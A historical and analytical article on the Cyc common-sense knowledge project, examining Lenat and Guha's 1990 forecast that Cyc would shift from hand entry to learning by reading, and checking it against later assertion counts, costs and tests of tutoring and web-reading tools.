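# Lenat and Guha's 1990 Cyc midterm report and its forecast that Cyc would learn by reading

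## What Cyc was and what the 1990 report predicted

Cyc is a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in a form that a computer can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984. In 1990, Lenat and R. V. Guha, who by then led the project together, published a report on its first five years. They expected that around the mid-1990s Cyc would increasingly learn by reading ordinary text, and people would add less of its knowledge piece by piece.

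### Why Lenat started Cyc

The practical successes of AI in the early 1980s were mostly expert systems, which held a specialist's rules of thumb for one narrow task, such as medical diagnosis or scheduling factory machines. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for ordinary competence at many such tasks. Performance collapsed outside the task. Their example is a program for diagnosing skin diseases which, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might decide that the car had measles. Researchers called this weakness brittleness. Expert systems lacked the general knowledge that a person falls back on in an odd case.

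What the skin program lacked was a statement such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases", one of the examples in *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc. In simple logic it comes out as

$$\forall x\,\forall d\;\bigl(\mathrm{Inanimate}(x)\wedge \mathrm{Disease}(d)\rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Has}(x,d)\bigr)$$

or, in words: for any x and any d, if x is inanimate and d is a disease, then x does not have d. Add the fact that cars are inanimate and a program can rule out measles. Each such statement, whether a single fact or a general rule, is an assertion, and the stored body of assertions is the knowledge base. Cyc's builders came to write assertions in CycL, a formal language that extends the predicate logic of the formula above. Most of them hold only by default. One example from Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails during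 heart surgery.

Lenat had found the same gap in a different kind of program. Between 1975 and 1984 he wrote AM, which searched for interesting concepts in mathematics, and then Eurisko, which did similar work in half a dozen fields. Their early results surprised him, but both programs then stalled. He concluded that they had started with too little knowledge of the world to keep learning.

Lenat took up the remedy with Mary Shepherd at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. They set out to record what a writer assumes every reader already knows, for instance that nothing can be in two places at once. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) showed the procedure on a desk encyclopedia's three-sentence entry for coke, the fuel. They first encoded the entry's statements that coke is gray, hard and porous, and that people use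 it to extract metal from ore. Then they wrote down what the entry leaves out: half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, a process usually consumes its fuel, and nobody runs an industrial process unless its results are worth more than what goes into it. Finally, they moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, so that they had to enter a fact about all fuels only once.

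### Why hand entry had to come first

This was slow work. Encyclopedias already existed in electronic form, but in 1985 Lenat and colleagues dismissed the shortcut of having Cyc learn from them. The AI of the day could draw practically nothing from raw text, because understanding a sentence takes knowledge that the sentence does not contain.

Lenat's 1995 article compares two sentences. In one, the police arrested the demonstrators because "they feared violence", and in the other, because "they advocated violence". Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, so a program reading the second sentence has to decide which is meant before it can store anything. If "they" are the police, then the police arrested other people because the police themselves favored violence. That conflicts with two ordinary facts: police have the job of preventing violence, and they arrest people for what those people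 do. If "they" are the demonstrators, the reason fits the arrest, and the program can store the assertion that the demonstrators advocated violence. In the first sentence, the same background knowledge suggests that "they" are the police, because people who fear an event and can stop it tend to act. A program without this knowledge can only guess, and every wrong guess adds a false assertion to the knowledge base, which can make the program misread later sentences.

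Lenat argued that word statistics could not settle such cases, but that a few facts about police and demonstrators turned the task "from impossible to trivial". He made the same point with "The box is in the pen", where readers need to know the sizes of the objects to tell that the pen is an enclosure and not a writing tool.

Lenat thought that learning in general, like reading, requires knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, a 1989 editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, he argued that most learning happens "at the fringe of what we already know". In an example from the 1985 plan, a worker enters the alloy Britannia metal by copying the existing entry for pewter and editing the few points on which the two differ. A larger knowledge base is more likely to already contain an entry similar to the next one. A program with little knowledge has few similar entries to work from, so it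 learns slowly and its knowledge remains limited.

Lenat saw two ways out of this circle. One was to build a machine with an infant's instincts and a suitable body and raise it for years, including through kindergarten. The other, which he called "priming the pump", was for people to codify the tens of millions of things that "everybody knows", after which the machine would learn in the ordinary way. Cyc was the second approach at full scale. Once the knowledge base was large enough, Lenat expected to teach it much like a pupil, with graded readings, questions, and help with hard passages.

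The argument has a simple quantitative form. Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched curves of learning speed against the amount already known. The curve for hand entry is roughly flat, while the curve for learning from text starts near zero and climbs. Put in terms of cost, let $K$ be the amount of knowledge in the system, $h$ the cost of adding an assertion by hand, and $r(K)$ the cost of adding one by reading, with human help and corrections included. If $h$ stays about level and $r(K)$ falls as $K$ grows, then at some size $K^*$

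$$r(K^*) = h$$

and past that size reading is the cheaper method. Lenat's 1989 word for this point was "crossover".

The whole timetable depends on the value of $K^*$, and the reasoning behind that value was thin. Lenat and Feigenbaum cited three estimates of how many concepts a person has, all near one million. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed four new lasting memories per hour from birth to adulthood. The third came from a Japanese dictionary project and was based on a count of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. These are estimates of how much people know, not how much a program needs to know in order to read. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a system would need 20 to 50 percent of the million. They reasoned that a listener who fails to recognize a speaker's chosen concept several times in a row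 is missing too much. They extended this reasoning to analogies by assuming that useful analogies are spread evenly over all concepts. They admitted that the spread might well be uneven, and said that the way to find out was to build the system.

Lenat and Guha ranked their conclusions from most to least strongly believed. They placed the programme of hand entry, then reading, then independent discovery near the bottom, with what they called "a moderate basis". They cited only "suggestive evidence" that all this might happen before 2000.

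### The forecast of 1990

In *CYC: A Midterm Report*, Lenat and Guha (1990) turned this general programme into expectations for the next five years. Their central expectation was that, around the mid-1990s, automated or semi-automated entry from online texts would increasingly replace hand entry. The term "semi-automated" leaves room for people to help with the reading.

Lenat and Guha predicted that, after the change, natural language understanding (converting ordinary sentences into assertions) would become the dominant way of acquiring knowledge, and machine learning the dominant way of policing it. Policing might involve the kind of work described in Lenat's editorial of the year before, which said Cyc was already helping its builders detect conflicts and errors, notice gaps, and spot cases where two people had entered the same knowledge under different names. The staff would shift from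 writing assertions to tutoring Cyc when it got stuck.

The report's forecast of Cyc's size was more modest than its other forecasts. Cyc had over a million assertions in 1990, and Lenat and Guha expected almost a tenfold increase in five years, which would be just under 10 million assertions if the starting count is rounded to one million.

Lenat and Guha set out three levels of success for the end of the 1990s, labeled good, better and best. They believed there was a good chance of reaching "better". They also imagined that by 2015 nobody would think of buying a machine without common sense.

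Lenat and Guha hedged this forecast, calling the switch to reading their "hope and expectation". In the abstract they said they would argue how and why the project "might conclude" after five more years. They expected the stage of hand entry to end then, but they did not promise a complete knowledge base by 1995. *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense*, the companion article of August 1990, gives the size of the eventual knowledge base as on the order of 100 million axioms. Just under 10 million assertions would be about a tenth of that, if axioms and assertions are comparable units, and reading would have had to supply most of the remainder.

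A Cyc with 10 million assertions, all typed in by specialists, would have met Lenat and Guha's forecast of size but not their more important forecast, that Cyc would learn by reading. A smaller Cyc would have met that forecast if it had taken most of its new assertions from text, with people answering its questions.

### How the targets moved

Reading had a much smaller place in the original plan. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues proposed to spend the first phase encoding about 400 encyclopedia articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. From 1988 to 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would then add the rest of a 30,000-article desk encyclopedia by copying and editing. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the planners assumed that a worker could encode one paragraph a day, which they considered a conservative estimate. At that rate the work would take 30,000 working days,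 or 150 person-years at 200 days a year, which is equivalent to thirty people working for five years.

The 1985 plan is unusual in stating what failure would mean at each of its eight milestones and long-run goals. Some failures called only for better tools. If the screen interface proved no faster than a text editor, the planners would improve the text editors. Others were more serious. In late 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and the planners guessed that the rate would settle at about one new entry per ten articles after the first few thousand articles. If the rate did not fall, they might have to reorganize the common-sense knowledge to keep it from exploding in size. If they could not represent a sample of every type of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Continued failure to make good use of a large team "could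 be fatal".

One of these 1985 contingency plans was for Cyc to learn by reading. If the encyclopedia was nowhere near finished after a decade, and work on connecting Cyc to language programs was going well, then perhaps Cyc could "read" some of the remaining articles on its own.

Two years later, learning through language had become the second of three stages. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that entering knowledge by hand would take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million, and would produce a knowledge base of under a million frames. Each frame is a record of one concept and its properties. Learning through language might take another decade.

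Lenat's 1989 editorial attached numbers and dates to the crossover itself. Cyc then had about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times more again by the end of 1994:

$$0.5\text{ million}\times 10 = 5\text{ million},\qquad 5\text{ million}\times 10 = 50\text{ million}$$

It would become cost-effective at "roughly that point" to let the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts. The project had begun in September 1984 and the crossover had always been due ten years later, so Lenat jokingly answered the question in the editorial's title with the date September 1, 1994. As evidence of progress, he reported that each new fact took less and less work to enter, but he gave no figures.

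| Year | Source | Size | When | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 1993 | More hand entry and commercial products, with reading as a fallback |
| 1987 | Lenat and Feigenbaum | Under 1 million frames | After about a decade | About a decade of learning through language |
| 1989 | Lenat | About 50 million entries | End of 1994 | Crossover to learning from online texts |
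| 1990 | Lenat and Guha | Just under 10 million assertions | About 1995 | Reading as the dominant source of knowledge |

The units differ from row to row. A frame can hold many facts, and an "entry" in 1989 may not be the same thing as an "assertion" in 1990, so only large differences mean much. The last two rows do differ greatly. The 1989 schedule set a target of 5 million entries by mid-1990, but the 1990 report put the knowledge base at a little over one million assertions. Lenat had apparently missed the first of his two tenfold steps by a wide margin. The 1989 schedule then required adding 10 million entries a year to go from 5 million to 50 million in four and a half years, while the 1990 version required fewer than 2 million a year.

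Lenat and Guha barely changed the date of the crossover, keeping it in the mid-1990s, but cut the planned size to a fifth. If $K^*$ was about 50 million, as the 1989 editorial implies, a project aiming for just under 10 million by 1995 should have expected the crossover years later. A lower estimate of $K^*$ would justify keeping the date, and a change in what they were counting would explain part of the drop in size. The same pattern would also appear if the ten-year schedule was set first, in 1984, and the sizes were chosen to fit it.

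In his 1995 article, Lenat gave a still lower figure. He recalled that the plan had been to start with a million axioms written by hand, about the number he then counted in Cyc, and that language understanding and machine learning would take over from the mid-1990s. By the report's count, Cyc had already passed a million assertions in 1990, when Lenat and Guha still thought the change was about five years away. Lenat also wrote in 1995 that he and Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success".

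## What the project's own figures and statements show

The switch from hand entry to reading was due by November 1995. In an article that month, Lenat wrote that the knowledge base held about a million handmade axioms (the article uses "axiom" and "assertion" interchangeably), the product of a person-century of work. The 1990 report had forecast almost ten times as many by then. Reading had not taken over from hand entry either. Lenat wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" at which Cyc would support language understanding and machine learning, and that hopes for both over the next ten years were very high.

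According to the article, the staff spent nearly all their daily work that year building and extending hundreds of specialized contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a visit to a supermarket. A context is a set of assertions that share assumptions, for example that the people involved are healthy and that there is enough light to see by. The staff still entered these assertions by hand. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more statements from the handmade ones, but it had not learned them from text.

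### Why the counts are weak evidence

A count of just over a million in 1990 and about a million in 1995 looks like five years without progress. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, and the article gives a fair reason. Cyc's knowledge base covered about 1,000 occupations. Stating separately for each occupation that its members rarely belong to each of the others would take

$$1{,}000\times 999 = 999{,}000$$

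rules of the form "Surgeons are rarely masons". The team instead entered one general rule, that two professions are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand simple assertions such as "Surgeons are doctors". Cyc could draw much the same conclusions from a thousandth of the entries. Replacing narrow rules with a general one therefore improves a knowledge base while making it smaller.

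The team had also changed the language it used to represent knowledge. Early Cyc's frames were awkward for statements relating three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", for statements about what somebody believes, and for assertions about other assertions. Moving to a form of predicate logic solved this. The team also dropped the numerical certainties it had attached to every assertion, because people were making the numbers up. Liu (2025), whose history of Cyc draws on archives, dates a large rewrite to around 1990 and says that the staff re-entered knowledge in the new language. The total could therefore have stayed the same even though the staff had done a good deal of work.

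Counting axioms also gives a trivial fact the same weight as a difficult rule. At 1,600 working hours a year, a person-century is 160,000 hours, or about ten minutes for each of the million axioms. According to Liu, Lenat later estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to work it out and test it. Both figures can be right if most of the million axioms were short facts like the one about surgeons.

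These points partly excuse the missed target of 1990, but they equally weaken the much larger totals that Lenat and his company announced later. The totals also do not show whether a person or a reading program supplied each assertion, which is what the forecast was about.

### A company, and an appeal to the public

Lenat founded Cycorp at the end of 1994, and the project moved there from MCC in 1995. In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a Los Angeles Times report, Hiltzik (2001) described a staff of 65, about 20 of them philosophers. By then Cyc had 1.4 million assertions and had taken an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million. Its backers included the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. One of the philosophers, Charles Klein, spent the working day typing in assertions and answering Cyc's requests for clarification. Some of this work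 was already tutoring, but people were still writing assertions six years after the target date.

Between 1995 and 2001, the project added about 400,000 assertions with about 400 person-years of labor, or about 1,000 assertions per person-year. The 1995 figures give 10,000 per person-year. If Cyc had increasingly been learning by reading, this rate should have risen. The comparison is rough because the two labor estimates may not cover the same people, and some staff were presumably working on customers' projects or on the software.

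In 2001 Lenat turned to volunteers. Cycorp planned to give away part of the knowledge base under the name OpenCyc and keep a full version, about 20 times as large, for paying customers. Users could propose new facts, which a technical board would review. Liu reports that Lenat expected the public to enter 10 million assertions in 2002. In April of that year, The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), a summary of a CNN report, gave Lenat's forecast that within five years Cyc would know 100 million things, about as many as a typical person. Stanford Magazine put the count at about 1.5 million that spring. To reach 100 million by 2007, Cyc needed nearly 20 million new assertions a year, compared with the roughly 70,000 a year it had gained since 1995.

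Lenat still expected Cyc to learn by reading, but later than the 1990 report had forecast. Liu quotes a 2001 article by the journalist Clive Thompson, for whom Lenat drew Cyc's learning curve. The curve rose slowly from 1985 to 2000, while the staff entered knowledge by hand, and steeply from 2001, as the public joined in. Perhaps ten years later it would flatten, because Cyc would have read everything there was to read and spoken with everyone willing to teach it. After that, Cyc could learn more only by doing experiments.

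Far fewer people volunteered than the project needed. David Auerbach, in a Nautilus article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gave the total as 5 million after more than 25 years, which dates the figure to 2009 or later. Cycorp also tried an online game, FACTory, in which players judged whether statements were true, false or senseless, but Liu could find no figure for what it collected. Cycorp released the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and stopped distributing it in early 2017, saying that users had come to mistake the fragment for Cyc itself.

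MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) described a company of 54 employees that supported itself through contracts and cared about the services it sold mainly because they paid for the knowledge base. About half the revenue came from government agencies. Lenat told the magazine that maybe half of the funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go.

Cycorp's contracts added specialized knowledge to Cyc. Between 2004 and 2008 the company built a Terrorism Knowledge Base for the US government, with more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, their groups and their attacks. For the Cleveland Clinic it built a system that turned doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches, which by Lenat's account needed 120,000 new assertions. Such entries add to Cyc's total number of assertions, but facts about heart valves do little to help a program read a newspaper.

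### "Primed", then "done"

After 2002 the claims became harder to check, because fewer of them said what Cyc would do and by when.

| Date | Lenat's expectation or claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2005 the company was still paying for hand entry with contract work |
| 2001 | Everything there is to read, read by about 2011 | In 2021 Cycorp called language understanding "the next frontier" |
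| 2002 | 100 million things known by 2007 | About 5 million assertions in 2009 or later, and about 30 million in 2022 |
| 2005 | Countless programs running on Cyc, perhaps after two more decades | By 2025 only a short list of known applications |
| 2015 | Pump 95 percent primed | Far more assertions by 2018, but no switch to reading |
| 2016 | Cyc essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023 people still checked every axiom by hand |

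In 2005, MIT Technology Review reported that it could easily take another two decades to realize Lenat's commercial hope that a greatly expanded Cyc would underlie countless pieces of software. This was not a new date for learning by reading, but it does show that the expected wait had grown since 1995, when the forecast was for the "next 10 years".

Ten years later Lenat said in a lecture that the pump was 95 percent primed. According to Liu, Cyc then had about 15 million assertions. Taken literally, and measured in assertions, the claim implies that priming would be complete at

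$$\frac{15\text{ million}}{0.95}\approx 15.8\text{ million}$$

By February 2018 Lenat was reporting 24.5 million assertions, 50% more than the earlier count. He may have meant coverage rather than the number of assertions, in which case nobody outside the company could have tested the figure.

In March 2016 the claim changed from Cyc being nearly primed to Cyc being finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quoted Lenat on "the doneness of Cyc", which was one reason a new company, Lucid, was bringing it to market. Lenat added that work remained, but that most of the missing knowledge belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Lucid's chief executive, Michael Stewart, said the staff added that knowledge by interviewing a customer's experts and going through its documents. Makers of expert systems had worked the same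 way in the 1980s. If Cyc could have read the documents by itself, Lucid would have had good reason to advertise it.

Lenat (2018), in *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, a set of slides for petroleum engineers, again described Cyc as "more or less done", here meaning that a new application required only slight additions to the knowledge base. The slides also repeated the old plan that Cyc, once primed, "should actively, increasingly, help" to acquire more knowledge, including from texts. Cyc was thus done as a foundation for commercial products, but learning from text was still something it should do, although the 1980s plan had that second stage starting when the first was finished.

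### What the totals add up to

| Year | Assertions | Work to date | Cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Over 1 million | | |
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 person-years | |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 person-years | $50 million |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | | $60 million |
| 2009 or later | 5 million | | |
| 2015 | 15 million | | |
| 2018 | 24.5 million | 2,000 person-years | $200–220 million |
| 2021 | Over 25 million | Over 2,000 person-years | About $250 million |
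| 2022 | About 30 million | | |

Liu gives totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. They are based on a spreadsheet of every figure Liu found in Lenat's talks and papers, press reports and former employees' online posts. The collection is careful, but it consists of the project's own statements, which have not been audited. The 2018 slides show where such totals come from. They list 1,000 person-years and $120 million for the project itself, plus another 1,000 person-years by collaborators, valued at $100 million on one slide and $80 million on others. They also give Cyc's size as 24.5 million axioms in one place and 21 million in another.

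The later figures contain one piece of evidence in the project's favor. The cost of adding an assertion fell, as Lenat's theory of priming predicts. Between 2001 and 2018 Cyc gained about 23 million assertions. Even if all the collaborators' work fell within those years, that is about 15,000 per person-year, compared with 1,000 in the late 1990s. Liu likewise estimates that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015.

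Easier entries could also explain the sevenfold saving. Liu points out that most additions after 2015 probably served particular customers, and that formalizing a bank's written rules takes less effort than working out what everybody knows about fruit and vegetables. Practice and better tools would lower the cost further. The totals give only one average cost for everything added, so they cannot show whether the cost of reading, $r(K)$, ever fell below the cost of hand entry, $h$. The saving may have come entirely from cheaper hand entry.

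### The last statements

Almost every figure so far comes from Lenat or from a company selling Cyc, and outsiders had little chance to check them. Stephen Wolfram, a software entrepreneur who discussed working with Lenat for years, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he was promised access to Cyc several times but never got it, and that Lenat eventually said, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus". Statements from Lenat or the company are most credible when they go against their own interest, and there are two such statements about Cyc learning by reading.

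*Technology Overview*, a sales document that Cycorp posted in 2021, highlights a "quarter-billion-dollar" effort to give Cyc its initial knowledge and hundreds of deployments, but states that no AI, including Cyc, could automatically read and understand unrestricted text. It gives the same reason Lenat gave in 1985, a lack of background knowledge, and still presents Cyc as the remedy. By 2021 Cyc had more than 25 million assertions, of which only about 2 percent concerned the words and grammar of particular languages. Cycorp reported that its team was ahead of schedule on "a longer path" to full understanding, but did not specify the milestones.

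In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus said that games and language software had sped up the work, but that people still checked each axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base. The checkers asked whether it was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which context it belonged in. A program could still have proposed axioms for people to approve, which would fit the semi-automated entry that the 1990 forecast allowed for. But if every assertion needs a human check, adding one by reading will always take at least as much human work as that check, however much the system already knows.

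According to Liu, Lenat and Marcus also conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc did. Both chatbots were built on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, without hand-entered knowledge. Lenat and Marcus hoped that such systems might translate English into CycL. Cyc would then depend on them for the reading that its own hand-entered knowledge was supposed to make possible.

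Lenat died in August 2023. In 2025, Liu found that Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses, which is the last firm information about the company. Its income had apparently come entirely from commercial work since 2016. Cycorp did not reply when Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base now was, how much it cost to add a fact, who ran the company, and whether it had tried Cyc on public tests of language and reasoning.

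## What tests of tutoring and reading measured

For the 1990 forecast to come true, people had to be able to tutor Cyc in ordinary language, and Cyc had to turn text into assertions without a specialist translating it. Cycorp tested both abilities, mostly between 2000 and 2006. Most of the tests were the company's own, but its researchers described their methods and counted their failures, so the results are easier to judge than the totals in Lenat's talks.

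### Tutoring by experts untrained in logic

The main test of tutoring was KRAKEN, a set of tools that Cycorp built for Rapid Knowledge Formation, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. *Knowledge Formation and Dialogue Using the KRAKEN Toolset* (Panton, Miraglia and colleagues, 2002) describes its users as subject experts with no background in AI or logic. They typed English, which KRAKEN translated into CycL and then back into English for them to check. If a sentence had several possible meanings, KRAKEN prompted the expert to choose the intended one. The project's final report, *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), gives a made-up example in which an expert types "Do Americans eat dogs?" and has to specify whether "dogs" means the animals or hot dogs, and then whether the question is about all Americans or only some.

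The program had three annual evaluations. In the first, on molecular biology, four experts produced three mediocre rules over several weeks. In the second, two military experts spent a week describing battle plans. They entered 489 facts, not counting those Cyc deduced from them, and averaged about 11 an hour, just above the target of 10. They also wrote ten rules in five days, which Matthews found very encouraging because even junior knowledge engineers often cannot write rules.

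In the third year, three military veterans described how to judge what troops can see from a piece of terrain. They produced 40 to 52 assertions an hour. Cycorp's ontologists, the specialists who write CycL, produced 13 to 37 an hour over a similar period, though Matthews acknowledged that the ontologists' assertions may have been more complex.

The veterans were now drawing flowcharts, so the rise from 11 to about 50 an hour does not mean that Cyc had become five times better at conversation. They made most of the precise questions in the boxes by combining or editing questions from a library. Their charts had 54 boxes and 72 links but yielded 2,251 assertions, or about 18 for each box or link. Many of these presumably recorded the structure of the chart and its questions, not separate facts about terrain. The veterans had also worked out the content beforehand with ontologists, who later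 added a few boxes and joined the pieces together.

Deep understanding of text was one of thirteen goals in Lenat's proposal for the project, but KRAKEN's ability to process English remained limited. By the end, according to Matthews, it handled simple sentences fairly well but could not yet connect a pronoun to something in an earlier sentence. Understanding most newspaper paragraphs requires that ability. The experts had trouble too, because English blurs distinctions that CycL requires. Throughout the project, they struggled with the difference between individuals and breeds. "Moses and Princess are dogs" is about two individuals and "Poodles and dachshunds are dogs" is about two breeds, so CycL needs a different relation for each.

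Another experiment from the same DARPA program compared knowledge bases built by subject experts with those built by professional knowledge engineers. Experts could tutor the system, but Schrag, Pool and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools*, concluded that teams of experts and engineers might work better than experts alone.

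### Filling in forms

Cycorp got higher speeds by giving up free conversation. Its Factivore tool had people fill in the blanks on a form in English, and a template behind the form already fixed the CycL. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, 2005) reported that lightly trained people, some of them volunteers, had entered half a million assertions about terrorist attacks this way, at an average of 96 an hour. At that rate, the work took about 5,200 hours.

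The half-million figure seems inconsistent with other counts. The same paper reports tens of thousands of useful assertions from the terrorism work, along with many incorrect ones, and accounts of the finished Terrorism Knowledge Base put its total at just over 200,000 assertions. The rate of 96 an hour therefore measures how fast people entered assertions, and the rate for useful knowledge was probably lower. The hourly figure also leaves out the work of the ontologists who wrote the templates, and who had therefore already decided what to ask and how to express the answers.

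Forms did not solve the problem of collecting rules. Witbrock and colleagues found that tools for getting rules from untrained people were slow and mostly ineffective. Experts in the DARPA project wrote about three rules an hour.

### From an English sentence to an assertion

In the same year, Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, in *Searching for Common Sense*, tested a program that used Google to find facts for Cyc. It did not read pages from beginning to end. It started from a gap in the knowledge base and looked for a sentence that would fill it. *Common Sense Reasoning* illustrates the method with Lenat's own occupation:

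1. The program starts with an incomplete assertion, `(occupation Lenat ?WHAT)`, and generates search phrases from it, such as "Doug Lenat has been a" and "Lenat is a".
2. Google returns a page containing the words "Lenat has been a professor of". The program parses what follows the search phrase and looks up "professor" in Cyc's dictionary, which links English words to concepts.
3. It puts the concept into the gap, which gives `(occupation Lenat Professor)`.
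4. It compares the result with the knowledge base. Had it found "Lenat is a prime example", it might have taken "prime" in the wrong sense and proposed that Lenat's occupation was a prime number. Cyc's assertions about numbers and occupations rule that out.
5. It turns the assertion back into English and searches again. "Lenat is a professor" or a similar phrase gets results. "Doug Lenat has been a paramedic", which came from misreading a page about machine translation, gets none, so the program drops it.
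6. A person reviews what is left and approves the correct assertions for the knowledge base.

The fourth step uses background knowledge much as Lenat had said a reader must. But the program had the whole web to search, so it could skip any page it failed to parse. Another page might give the same fact more simply. A reader that has to get through a particular article cannot skip its sentences about police and demonstrators.

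### How often the reader was right

Matuszek and colleagues ran 348 queries, which produced 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already had 384 of them. The consistency check rejected 4 and the second web search rejected 566, leaving 61 new facts for review. The reviewer judged 32 of these correct, or 52 percent.

The paper reports 77 new correct facts, but its table shows only 40, of which 32 passed the web check and 8 were in a sample of 53 statements that had failed it. The 77 is the number of statements the check sorted correctly, including 32 true ones it kept and 45 false ones it dropped.

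A similar slip makes the web check look better than it was. Matuszek and colleagues credited it with keeping 80 percent of the new correct facts, which is 32 out of 40. But the 8 correct facts it had lost came from a sample of fewer than a tenth of the rejects. If that sample was typical, the check discarded about

$$566\times\frac{8}{53}\approx 85$$

correct facts. It would then have kept 32 out of 117, or about 27 percent. Losing true facts matters little if the web offers plenty more, as the researchers argued, but it does slow the reader down. Google allowed them 3,000 searches a day, and this run used about 4,300. Someone typing into forms at 96 an hour would enter 32 facts in 20 minutes.

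Cyc's knowledge base caught surprisingly few errors at the consistency stage. There were four, including the claim that Iran is north of Iran. The knowledge base had also helped earlier by limiting the program to concepts of the right type for each gap, but the published figures do not show how many mistakes this prevented.

In a larger test, Shah, Schneider and colleagues searched for facts about 413 terrorist groups (*Automated Population of Cyc*, 2006). The program found 1,045 candidate facts, of which 324 passed the automatic checks. Human judges accepted 156 of those, or 48 percent. The judges checked only whether each fact was a reasonable reading of the page, not whether it was true, so the share of true facts may have been lower.

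Accuracy depended heavily on the type of fact. Of 180 founding dates that passed the automatic checks, 102 were correct, and these made up almost two thirds of all the correct facts. Only 4 of 39 statements about location were correct. Some errors came from confusing groups with the same name, such as the National Liberation Armies of Bolivia and Colombia. Five groups with common or ambiguous names accounted for 51 wrong facts. Other errors came from cutting names short, as when the program read "Clark County, Ohio" and extracted only "Clark County". Better handling of names would have fixed many of these mistakes without giving the program any more common sense.

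Both tests collected facts about particular organizations, people and countries. *Common Sense Reasoning* acknowledges that texts are unlikely to state the knowledge Cyc most needed, such as that people who die stay dead. A simpler tool from Witbrock and colleagues came closer to collecting such knowledge. It scanned web pages about a class of things, such as cafés, and listed nearby nouns that might complete a statement about what cafés sell. Users then picked the right ones, reviewing 609 suggestions an hour and accepting 414. "Cafés sell coffee" is common-sense knowledge, but the program only picked out a word, and the user decided how it related to cafés.

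### Adding Wikipedia

Working outside Cycorp, Sarjant, Legg and colleagues (2009), in *“All you can eat” ontology-building*, added 35,000 new concepts from Wikipedia to ResearchCyc, the edition of Cyc for researchers, entirely automatically. They gave ResearchCyc assertions one at a time, and it rejected those that contradicted its existing knowledge. Twenty-two people assessed the results and found that the program had usually put new concepts in the right category and correctly distinguished individuals from classes.

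The full version of Cyc had about 280,000 concepts in 2005. Adding 35,000 without hand entry is a success for Lenat's idea that a program with knowledge can acquire more, but it is weaker evidence about reading. In *Bill Gates is not a Parking Meter*, Legg and Sarjant described harvesting knowledge from Wikipedia's network of categories, using Cyc's own categories as an extra check on accuracy. Wikipedia's editors had already done much of the sorting, so the program had less English to interpret than it would have in an ordinary article. Cycorp was also still checking by hand in 2023.

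### When reading would be cheaper

These experiments make it possible to put rough numbers on the crossover from hand entry, at cost $h$, to reading, at cost $r$. Suppose that a person takes $c$ minutes to check each assertion a program proposes, and that a share $p$ of the proposals is correct. Getting one correct assertion takes $1/p$ checks on average, so

$$r=\frac{c}{p}$$

Typing facts into forms at 96 an hour costs $h=60/96=0.625$ minutes each. If half the proposals are correct, as in the web tests, reading is cheaper only when

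$$c<0.5\times 0.625\approx 0.31\text{ minutes}$$

or about 19 seconds a check. Witbrock and colleagues timed people reviewing 900 sentences that Cyc had generated as plausible guesses. Reviewers managed about four a minute when they could skip sentences they were unsure of, but only one a minute on an unfamiliar subject where they had to look up the truth. Reading therefore wins narrowly at 15 seconds a check and loses badly at 60.

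| What the program proposed | Time per check | Share accepted | Cost of one accepted | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web facts, with unsure cases skipped | 15 seconds | 50% | 30 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Web facts, with the truth looked up | 60 seconds | 50% | 2 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Nouns from web pages | 6 seconds | 68% | 9 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Rules, with light editing | 2.8 minutes | 42.5% | 6.6 minutes | 20 minutes |
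| Rules, without editing | 2.8 minutes | 7.5% | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |

The first two rows combine accuracy from the web tests with checking speeds from a different task, and skipped sentences would raise the 30-second figure. The nouns show the clearest improvement, taking about a quarter as long as filling in forms.

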